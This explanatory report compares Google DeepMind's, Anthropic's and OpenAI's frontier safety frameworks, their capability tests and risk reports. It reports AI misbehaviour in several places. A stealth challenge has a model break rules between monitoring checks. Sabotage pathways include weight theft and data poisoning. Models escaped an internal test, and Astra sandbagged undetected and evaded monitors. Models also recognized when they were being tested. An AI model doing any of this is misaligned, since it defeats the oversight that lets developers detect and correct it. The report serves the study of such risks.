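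Google did not report extra tests of this kind for the next update. In September, the company concluded that Gemini 3.8 Flash was unlikely to reach any threshold because it was not materially more capable than Gemini 3.7 Flash in the relevant areas (Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026)). The earlier results were recent, since the new model's card appeared less than three weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash's. But Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached two alert thresholds, which left less margin for an unnoticed gain in capability.

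### What was different about Gemini 4 Argon?

Google gave cyber defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon first, on September 30, 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Developers, businesses, scientists and consumers got access with the general release on October 13 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

Early access lets defenders use a model's hacking ability to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. But thirteen days is a short head start, because an organization may need much longer to repair its systems after it learns of a flaw.

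Google published its safety report on Argon the same month. The report assesses the model against the CCLs and describes tests of how well the safeguards handle harmful requests about cyberattacks and CBRN threats, and how well they withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. A developer needs this evidence once it can't show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Google's rules require it to add safeguards if it can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL.

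The report's two holistic assessments, one on AI research and one on loss of control (the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system), cover evidence that ability tests leave out.

#### AI research

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had measured progress toward its AI research CCLs with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that take a skilled person several hours. A score of 1 means the model matched a human expert's solution. Deep Think averaged 0.96, Gemini 3 Pro 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution cut it to 94.

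Even so, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold. That judgment is consistent with the model's scores because the tasks cover only a small part of what researchers do. Researchers also have to choose questions, design experiments and decide whether to believe the results. So once models beat the human solution, a high score is weak evidence of whether research as a whole is getting faster.

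The holistic assessment of Argon addresses that question more directly. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration, but it also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated. Both can be true. If a project has five 10-day stages and AI cuts one to a single day, that stage is 90% shorter but the whole project is only 18% shorter.

The second finding is a useful warning because it shows where the next gains could come from. If AI shortened three more stages by the same amount, the project would take 14 days instead of 50.

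#### Loss of control

To assess loss-of-control risk, a developer needs to know what a model can do, what it tends to do and what would stop it. For example, when Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro, outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency to deceive people strategically in certain limited circumstances. The company still concluded that severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was bad at acting unnoticed and at working out its own situation. It solved 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges.

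In one stealth challenge, the model works in customer support and can handle more requests by breaking the rules, but a separate system checks its work from time to time. The model gets the best score if it figures out when the checks happen and breaks the rules only between them. A model that can't do this would probably be caught if it tried something similar in real use.

This argument gets weaker as models improve. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always solved three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model could solve consistently. By August, Gemini 3.7 Flash could recognize when it was in a test, although it couldn't get around the test's restrictions. Good behavior in tests is also less informative once a model can recognize them.

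Google's Argon report spends about two pages on the CCL assessment and about eleven on the holistic assessment of loss of control, including roughly three on its key assumptions. A separate section examines the model's tendencies, including cheating and "specification gaming", which means meeting the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose.

Stating the assumptions lets a reader see what could make the conclusion wrong. For example, a developer might argue that a model can't cause serious damage because people review all of its important actions. If staff later stop reviewing some of them, the conclusion may no longer hold. A CCL assessment wouldn't show this, because the model and its test scores haven't changed.

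### How much warning did the alerts give?

The cyber alert gave the most warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold by the summer of 2025, and more than a year later Gemini 3.7 Flash was still below the CCL. If Argon or a later model was the first to reach the cyber CCL, Google had at least 14 months to prepare, much longer than the few months that safeguards might take to build.

However, the long warning made the alert less useful over time. Every model in the table reached the cyber alert threshold, so by 2026 Google could no longer use the alert to tell a model just over the threshold from one close to the CCL. It needed the harder challenges and expert reviews for that.

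The first CBRN alert gave no clear warning, because Google couldn't rule out at the time that the model had reached the CCL. Only later analysis showed that there had been time to spare. The second alert came on August 13, 2026, 48 days before the first defenders got Argon and 61 days before the general release. If Google had started building its CBRN safeguards only then, it would have had less than nine weeks. It had more time because it had kept its 2025 safeguards running and strengthened them in July for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

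The alerts led Google to test more. It ran cyber tests more often after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and added tests for later models that might otherwise have had a lighter check. The CBRN alert for Deep Think also led to extra safeguards before release and an internal safety case.

There is much less evidence that the alerts changed whether or when Google released a model. The model cards from Deep Think to Gemini 3.8 Flash mention no release delayed or canceled because of an alert. The safeguards may have been ready in time, making a delay unnecessary, or Google may have already decided to release the models and used the wider assessment to work out how. Records of what the Responsibility and Safety Council considered, and of any release it refused or postponed, would show which explanation is right.

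## How do Anthropic and OpenAI combine tests with wider assessments?

Like Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI began with rules that tied safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic now relies less on thresholds and much more on long written assessments of overall risk. OpenAI still classifies its models by threshold, but it checks its automated tests against slower work by experts. It also now applies more of its safeguards while a model is in training.

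### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and later described it as a set of "if-then" commitments (Anthropic, 2026). If a model gained a specified dangerous ability, such as biological skill that could help someone make a weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

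An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model's release if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed a threshold and Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. Anthropic also built a safety buffer into its tests, a feature that *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, singled out for praise.

The tests were due every three months, with a buffer meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) records how the first year went. One round of tests finished three days late because the testers wanted more time for elicitation. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic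 admitted that its methods couldn't predict a buffer with confidence and that it had used rough predictions instead.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests to six months so that testers wouldn't have to rush. But in the earlier invented example, where scores rise by 3 points a month, the three extra months add 9 points to the growth that the buffer must cover. Better elicitation could shrink the buffer by at most the 5 points set aside for the elicitation gap. If the calendar were the only trigger for a test, the alert threshold would therefore have to come down.

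Linking safeguards to thresholds did produce results. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025, and it says the policy led it to build better classifiers, automated filters that scan questions and answers for dangerous content.

### A trial run of a full assessment

Filters of this kind address misuse by people. Anthropic expected to need different evidence for models that might act against their operators, and in 2025 it practiced producing some. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning that Claude Opus 4 might take harmful actions of its own that contributed to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible.

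The team had planned to make three independent arguments: the model isn't able to commit serious sabotage, it doesn't intend to, and people would stop it if it tried. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project, Bowman (2025) explained why none was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, current models can already do a fair amount of harm. Bowman was fairly sure that they had no hidden hostile aims, but couldn't rule out that a rare conversation might make a model act out of character. Neither Anthropic nor its competitors had all the monitoring that the third argument required.

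The team instead made a few dozen smaller claims and used them to assess nine pathways to catastrophe. These included the model tampering with safety research, planting hidden weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of future models, stealing its own weights, and distorting decisions inside a government. For each pathway, the team explained in a couple of pages which claims applied and why the remaining risk was low.

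Tests supported some of these claims. In one test, SHADE-Arena, the model has to complete an innocent task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. When Opus 4 used its extended thinking mode, it couldn't avoid mentioning the secret task, which made it easy to catch. But Anthropic had low confidence in its elicitation and thought better prompting might noticeably improve the model's performance.

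Other parts of the assessment relied on judgment. The team found it hardest to rule out a deliberate leak of Anthropic's own secrets, but it worried less about this pathway because a leak is several steps away from a catastrophe. The team didn't put a number on the overall risk because it couldn't agree on one.

The first attempt took about six months and ran to some 60 pages. Most of the last few months went on gathering information from hundreds of people about who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. This revealed a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, although two or three of the pathways depended on it. No test of the model would have found the problem, because it was in the company's own systems.

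An internal team checked the facts and wrote a critique. METR did the same as an outside reviewer, and it had access to an unredacted version and could request information from many parts of the company. Both disputed some details but accepted the conclusion.

The report's weakness was that it came out in late October 2025, about five months after Opus 4. By then Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report didn't cover. These newer models more often recognized that they were in a test, so some of the evidence for Opus 4 wouldn't have applied to them. Bowman expected later reports to be faster because they could reuse much of the work.

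### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a sabotage report on the model rather than rely on that determination alone.

The newsletter writer Zvi had a similar worry. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

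Two weeks later, on February 24, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3. It gave three main reasons:

- Models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.
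- Governments had been slow to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to respond, but its own uncertainty made for a weak public case, and politicians cared more about growth and competitiveness.
- Some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND study that judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

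Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its own work. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, which explains how the models' abilities, the threat models and the safeguards fit together. Outside experts must review the Risk Reports in some circumstances.

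The main loss is that fewer of Anthropic's promises are binding. Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as public targets that it will grade itself on, "rather than being hard commitments". Under the old rule, Anthropic couldn't release a model that passed a threshold until the required safeguards were ready, even if the delay was expensive. If it misses a public target, it has to admit it but can carry on. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, but that is weaker than a requirement to pause.

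Anthropic replies that the old promise was partly empty, because it had never defined most of the ASL-4 safeguards and could have kept its word by defining them in a way that was easy to satisfy. It argues that doing so would have gone against the spirit of the policy, and that it was more honest to promise only what it could deliver. This argument is fair for the higher levels but less convincing for ASL-3, whose safeguards Anthropic had defined in detail and found feasible.

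A written argument can also be unconvincing. In its first Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR was criticizing the argument, not finding that the risk was high. Still, because Anthropic had published its reasoning, METR had something specific to reject, which it would not have had if Anthropic had only stated that the model was below a threshold.

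Anthropic has kept revising the policy. In late April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic set out the misalignment argument more formally than the other two, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide on the forum LessWrong.

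That argument has four steps, and the table lists the kinds of evidence that can support each one. Anthropic had already used many of these kinds of evidence in its pilot and in its first *Risk Report* (2026).

| Step in the argument | What tests can show | What still takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The models have limited ability to do harm covertly | How often a model completes a secret task without a monitor noticing | Whether testers drew out the model's full ability |
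| The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little expected harm | How often a model misbehaves, and in what ways | How much damage the same behavior could do in a high-stakes setting |
| Serious misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed is unlikely | Whether audits before release find any sign of it | How much to infer from training methods and earlier models |
| Safeguards reduce the risk further | How often monitoring catches planted examples | Whether staff would respond in time |

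The third step depends most on judgment, because a test can only find misalignment that shows up during testing. In the February report, Anthropic therefore also considered which behaviors its training rewards, its experience with earlier models, and how hard researchers had found it to deliberately create a subtly misaligned model.

How strong each step must be also depends on the others. In an invented example, there is a 1 in 50 chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, a 1 in 10 chance that it could carry out a harmful plan competently and covertly, and a 1 in 5 chance that monitoring would miss the attempt. Multiplied together, these give a risk of 1 in 2,500. If a later model has a 1 in 2 chance of being able to carry out such a plan, the risk rises to 1 in 500, even though the model is no more likely to have a hidden goal. To return to 1 in 2,500, the developer would have to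 cut the chance that monitoring misses an attempt to 1 in 25, or find much better evidence that the model has no such goal.

A model that is good at hiding its goals would probably also be good at avoiding monitors, so multiplying the chances as if they were independent would underestimate the risk.

It is also easy to overstate how well the safeguards work. Between its two Risk Reports, Anthropic published an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, the company corrected the update to make clear that its attackers had tried to defeat one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system. A reader of the original could have thought the fourth step was stronger than it was.

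In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous AI systems.

Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but was less confident in it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cybersecurity readers, the models had reached the top of the best task-based tests, which could no longer measure further progress. Anthropic had to look at its own work instead. Claude was writing a large majority of the code in the company's products, and research was moving significantly faster, although Anthropic didn't believe its speed had doubled.

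In version 3, a model reaches the threshold if it helps compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic clarified in April that this means doubling progress in what AI can do, not doubling researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought. Doubling progress is harder, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for computing time.

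The Risk Report has the advantage of also covering models that customers can't use. In it, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an internal system it has no plans to release. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. Model 2 may matter more for the speed of AI research than any released model, but a company that tested models only before release would have no reason to publish anything about it.

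Zvi also pointed out that the report covered events only up to July 15. He wrote that a one-month delay would have seemed fine a year earlier, but was "quite a while" by August 2026.

The report's most concrete finding about safeguards was a gap in their coverage. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they were not running on some 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Although the gap was unrelated to the models' capabilities, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, also to no higher than "low". It applied the change retroactively because for eleven months the residual risk had been higher than the company believed.

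### Known weapons and new ones

Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's models at once. For each new model, the company publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. If the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must discuss how this affects the last Risk Report.

Anthropic makes two separate decisions about a model's chemical and biological weapons capabilities. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it could do the work of the rare experts that a group would need to develop a new one. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

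Tests are more useful for deciding whether a model could help someone make an existing weapon than whether it could help make a novel one. Someone who knows how to make an existing weapon can check the model's instructions against the correct ones. For a novel weapon, there are no correct instructions to compare against, and asking a model to invent such a weapon would itself be dangerous. Assessors can test related skills, such as designing experiments, but they have to judge whether those skills would let the model replace a rare expert.

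Anthropic made the same two decisions for several models in 2026, with varying confidence. It called the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers (*Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the system card). For Mythos 5.1, on September 1, Anthropic again decided against CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

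Anthropic allowed for this uncertainty by giving only vetted people and organizations direct access to Mythos 5.1. The public got Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. If Anthropic was wrong about CB-2, an attacker would still have to get past those safeguards or the vetting. But a well-resourced group is better able to do that than the amateur in the CB-1 threat model, so the safeguards may be weakest against the people who would gain most from a CB-2 model.

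Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to match its threat model more closely. As with Google's revised biological threshold, the change makes it harder to compare earlier decisions with later ones.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. A later version has two tiers. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a type of harm until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI needs such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

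Two kinds of testing determine the tier. Automated tests are quick enough to keep up with frequent updates. Slower "deep dives", such as attempts by experts to use the model for a realistic attack, check whether the automated results mean what they seem to. The automated tests are closer to early warnings, and the deep dives help determine whether the model has crossed the threshold.

For the wider assessment, OpenAI's staff then write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads both, assesses the risk that remains despite the safeguards and makes a recommendation (OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). The company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. Under certain conditions, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable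 protections (The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*).

OpenAI doesn't always wait for proof that a model has reached a threshold. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and use a person's files. A model met the threshold for High biological risk if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High anyway and activated the safeguards (OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*).

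Two weeks later, Google faced the same uncertainty about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and did not resolve it, whereas OpenAI had assigned the higher tier from the start. OpenAI's approach is simpler because the company can act without first resolving the uncertainty. The drawback is that "High" can mean either that a model is dangerous or that the company can't tell.

### From "cannot rule out" to release in four weeks

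In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether a model had reached Critical for the first time. The model, Astra, was still in development. For cyberattacks, one way to reach Critical is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| **August 7** | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
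| **August 18** | Announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework |
| **August 28** | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| **September 1** | Concluded that Astra had reached Critical, and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| **September 3** | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The first announcement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), relied on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the testing that followed. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better than the previous model,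 GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to full control.

OpenAI still had to use judgment. The threshold refers to "many" protected systems, but the expert results OpenAI described concern one browser and one operating system. The company decided that the evidence as a whole was enough. Any mistake would have been on the side of caution, because the higher tier brought stricter safeguards.

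The safeguards were harder to judge. In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters might catch the requests that the model didn't refuse. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first and planned to give more defenders access later.

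A model this capable could also do damage without a malicious user. After models escaped from an internal test in July, OpenAI built tests designed to induce a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When researchers told it to, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the company's monitors.

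A capability threshold doesn't determine how to weigh these results against each other. OpenAI gave more weight to Astra's better behavior, partly because the model had evaded monitors mostly when told to. That distinction is reasonable, but good behavior in tests is less convincing when a model can hide what it is doing.

OpenAI's release came 27 days after its first announcement. The company had treated a model as High for cyberattacks, the tier below Critical, since February and had strengthened its safeguards with each launch. In this respect, High worked as an alert threshold for Critical, giving OpenAI about six months of notice.

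### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. It rated both models Critical for cyberattacks and High for biological and chemical harm. Only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026)).

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the High and Critical biology tests, followed by "additional informational assessments". *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) collects some of the newer tests. In one, the model tries to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. In another, it runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, including designing the experiment and recovering from mistakes. OpenAI has not yet decided what result on the laboratory test would be worrying, so the test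 can inform a wider judgment but can't yet trigger an alert.

The company also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of Astra without safeguards. The experts asked short, open-ended questions, as an attacker with no specialist knowledge might, to see whether the model would suggest new biological threats. They found it weak at combining known ideas into novel ones. This was a full deep dive, but outsiders can't check it because publishing the details could help an attacker.

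An outside test shows more clearly what the wider assessment adds. The biosecurity group SecureBio got access to Astra on October 26 and found no distinct jump in its biological abilities. But when the testers turned off the separate filters, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, which earlier models had usually refused. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request (SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026)).

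The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the public would probably have been protected anyway. But one layer of protection had become much weaker from one model to the next, even though the models' abilities had hardly changed.

### Moving the review before the release

OpenAI also learned from the events of the summer that its safeguards depended too much on its estimates of capability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated what that model could do. OpenAI has since required monitoring during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for every model at least as capable as Sol. This adds about 20% to the computing cost, but makes it less likely that a model will go unmonitored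 because OpenAI underestimated it.

In September, OpenAI went further and proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" because AI is much harder to analyze rigorously than a plane or a nuclear plant. Similarly, Bowman had avoided the term "safety case" in the title of Anthropic's pilot because, in other industries, it implies decades of data on how often things fail.

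OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company keeps the model in an isolated environment without live internet access, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI tests the model's alignment before employees can use it, then monitors it closely. When the company releases the model to customers, it adds protections against large-scale misuse.

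The model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage. Each review can address a narrower question than whether the model is safe in general, such as whether it is safe for employees to use with a particular set of tools and monitoring. The timing of the reviews matters as much as their content. The models that escaped in July were still in an internal test, so a review held only before release would have come too late.

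## When do capability tests give the wrong signal?

A capability test can miss a dangerous ability, as a smoke detector with a weak battery can miss a fire. It can also suggest a danger that isn't there, as a detector does when burnt toast sets it off. Finally, it can measure ability when the danger comes from how the model behaves, and then even a good test will miss the danger, just as a working smoke detector can't detect carbon monoxide.

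### Why can a model be more capable than its score?

A capability test gives a lower bound on a model's ability. If a model solves 30 of 100 hacking challenges, testers know that it can solve at least those 30. Its failure on the other 70 doesn't show that it can't solve them, because it may have lacked time or the right tools, or it may not have tried.

Developers often use tests to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but even repeated failure is weaker evidence of this than it seems. If a model fails a task 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would fail all 100 attempts about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could succeed about 30 times. The 3% figure also applies only to the prompts and tools that the testers used.

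Testers usually limit how much computing time an AI agent can use, which is a common cause of low scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising these limits changes how capable agents appear, how difficult a task they can solve, and how fast the best models seem to be improving. For example, two successive models might score 40 and 42 under a tight limit, but 50 and 65 with more time. A developer that used the tight limit would underestimate both the newer model's ability and the rate of improvement, and its safety buffer depends on both.

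Scores can also become outdated without any change to the model. A co-author of a biology trial wrote for METR (2026) that outsiders might need months to develop tools and techniques that make a new model more useful. A test on release day can't include those later improvements.

Developers try to avoid underestimating a model by drawing out its abilities more thoroughly, which can include testing versions that don't refuse harmful requests. This raises the lower bound on its measured ability, but the developer still can't tell how much ability remains hidden. A second team can check the result by trying to get a higher score. If it raises the score from 30 to 50, the first result was much too low. If it reaches only 31 after weeks of work, the developer has more reason to trust the first result, although both teams may have missed the same technique.

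### What if the model recognizes the test?

More time and better tools don't help if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model that could score 70 deliberately scores 50, an alert set at 58 won't go off. GPT-6 Astra can underperform undetected when researchers tell it to, though that doesn't show it would do so unprompted.

A related problem, especially for tests of behavior, is that models can recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research found that a Claude 4.6 model said it might be in a test so often that Apollo's results couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

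It is hard to make a test look like ordinary use. In an experiment reported in April 2026, AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment and took some steps to conceal where the agent was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Researchers are looking for ways to detect sandbagging, and AISI published a comparison of ten methods in December 2025. Evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test or is holding back. This works only if the reasoning shows what is influencing the answer, and Astra has some control over whether it does.

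### Could a dangerous ability appear suddenly?

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that judgment but doubted that capability tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

A jump can come from smaller improvements in each skill. In the earlier example of a five-step task, a model that completed each step 60% of the time had about an 8% chance of completing the whole task. If a new model completes each step 90% of the time, that chance rises to 59%. Improving each skill by half makes the model more than seven times as likely to finish.

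Testing each step of a task separately would reveal a model's improvement earlier than testing the whole task, but only if the testers know the steps. For a novel weapon, nobody has a complete list of steps, and the hardest part may be combining skills that the tests measure one at a time.

Trends can also change. AISI has tracked how long a cyber task models can complete on their own, and that length has been doubling every few months. The doubling time has shortened, and recent models were above the earlier trend. A developer that had based its safety buffer on the earlier trend would have had less warning than it planned for.

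Developers can test more often during training or set their alerts lower, but neither helps if none of the tests measures the ability.

### When models outgrow the tests

False alarms become more likely when a test is too easy. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. The tests could no longer rule out a danger, but high scores didn't prove one either, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping someone do it. Anthropic cited this ambiguity when it rewrote its policy.

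Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, explains why a score alone reveals little about a system's abilities. A system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but both may still be poor if the questions were trivial. Two systems that both score 99% may have quite different abilities. To learn what a system can do, testers need to know how difficult each task is and which abilities it requires.

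For biology, this raises a practical question: does a model that beats experts on written questions actually help a beginner in a laboratory?

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

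All participants took a four-hour course on using AI before being assigned to a group. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

The participants worked alone on five tasks. They had received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. These tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

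The researchers had decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The AI group did slightly worse, but the difference could have been due to chance.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only | Chance of a result at least this favorable to AI if AI made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Completed all three core tasks** | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 76% |
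| **Completed cell culture** | 68.8% | 55.3% | 5.9% |
| **Completed cell culture, among people who met the attendance standard** | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 2.5% |

The cell culture results suggest that AI helped with at least one task. On average, the AI group also succeeded at it about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. The last row is the most favorable to AI, but it deserves less weight than the main result because it leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and because it is one of several comparisons.

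The AI group also got further on tasks that its members didn't finish. The researchers divided the four tasks after the introductory one into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown this.

Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they added afterwards. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). If 20% of novices could complete a task without AI, about 28% could with it, but the figure might be anywhere from 15% to 52%.

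The trial was too small to measure the effect precisely. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, which left only nine successes to compare. They calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

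### What does the trial imply for written tests?

The trial suggests that written tests overestimated how much models from mid-2025 could help novices in a laboratory. By contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on biosecurity-related tasks done on a computer.

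One explanation is that experts write the questions in biology tests, using precise technical terms. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, the models gave useful instructions for cell culture but often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. AI users requested materials sooner than the other group but were about as likely to request the right ones.

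Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. In the trial, both the group with AI and the group without it rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. As the trial went on, the group with AI became less convinced that it helped, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have.

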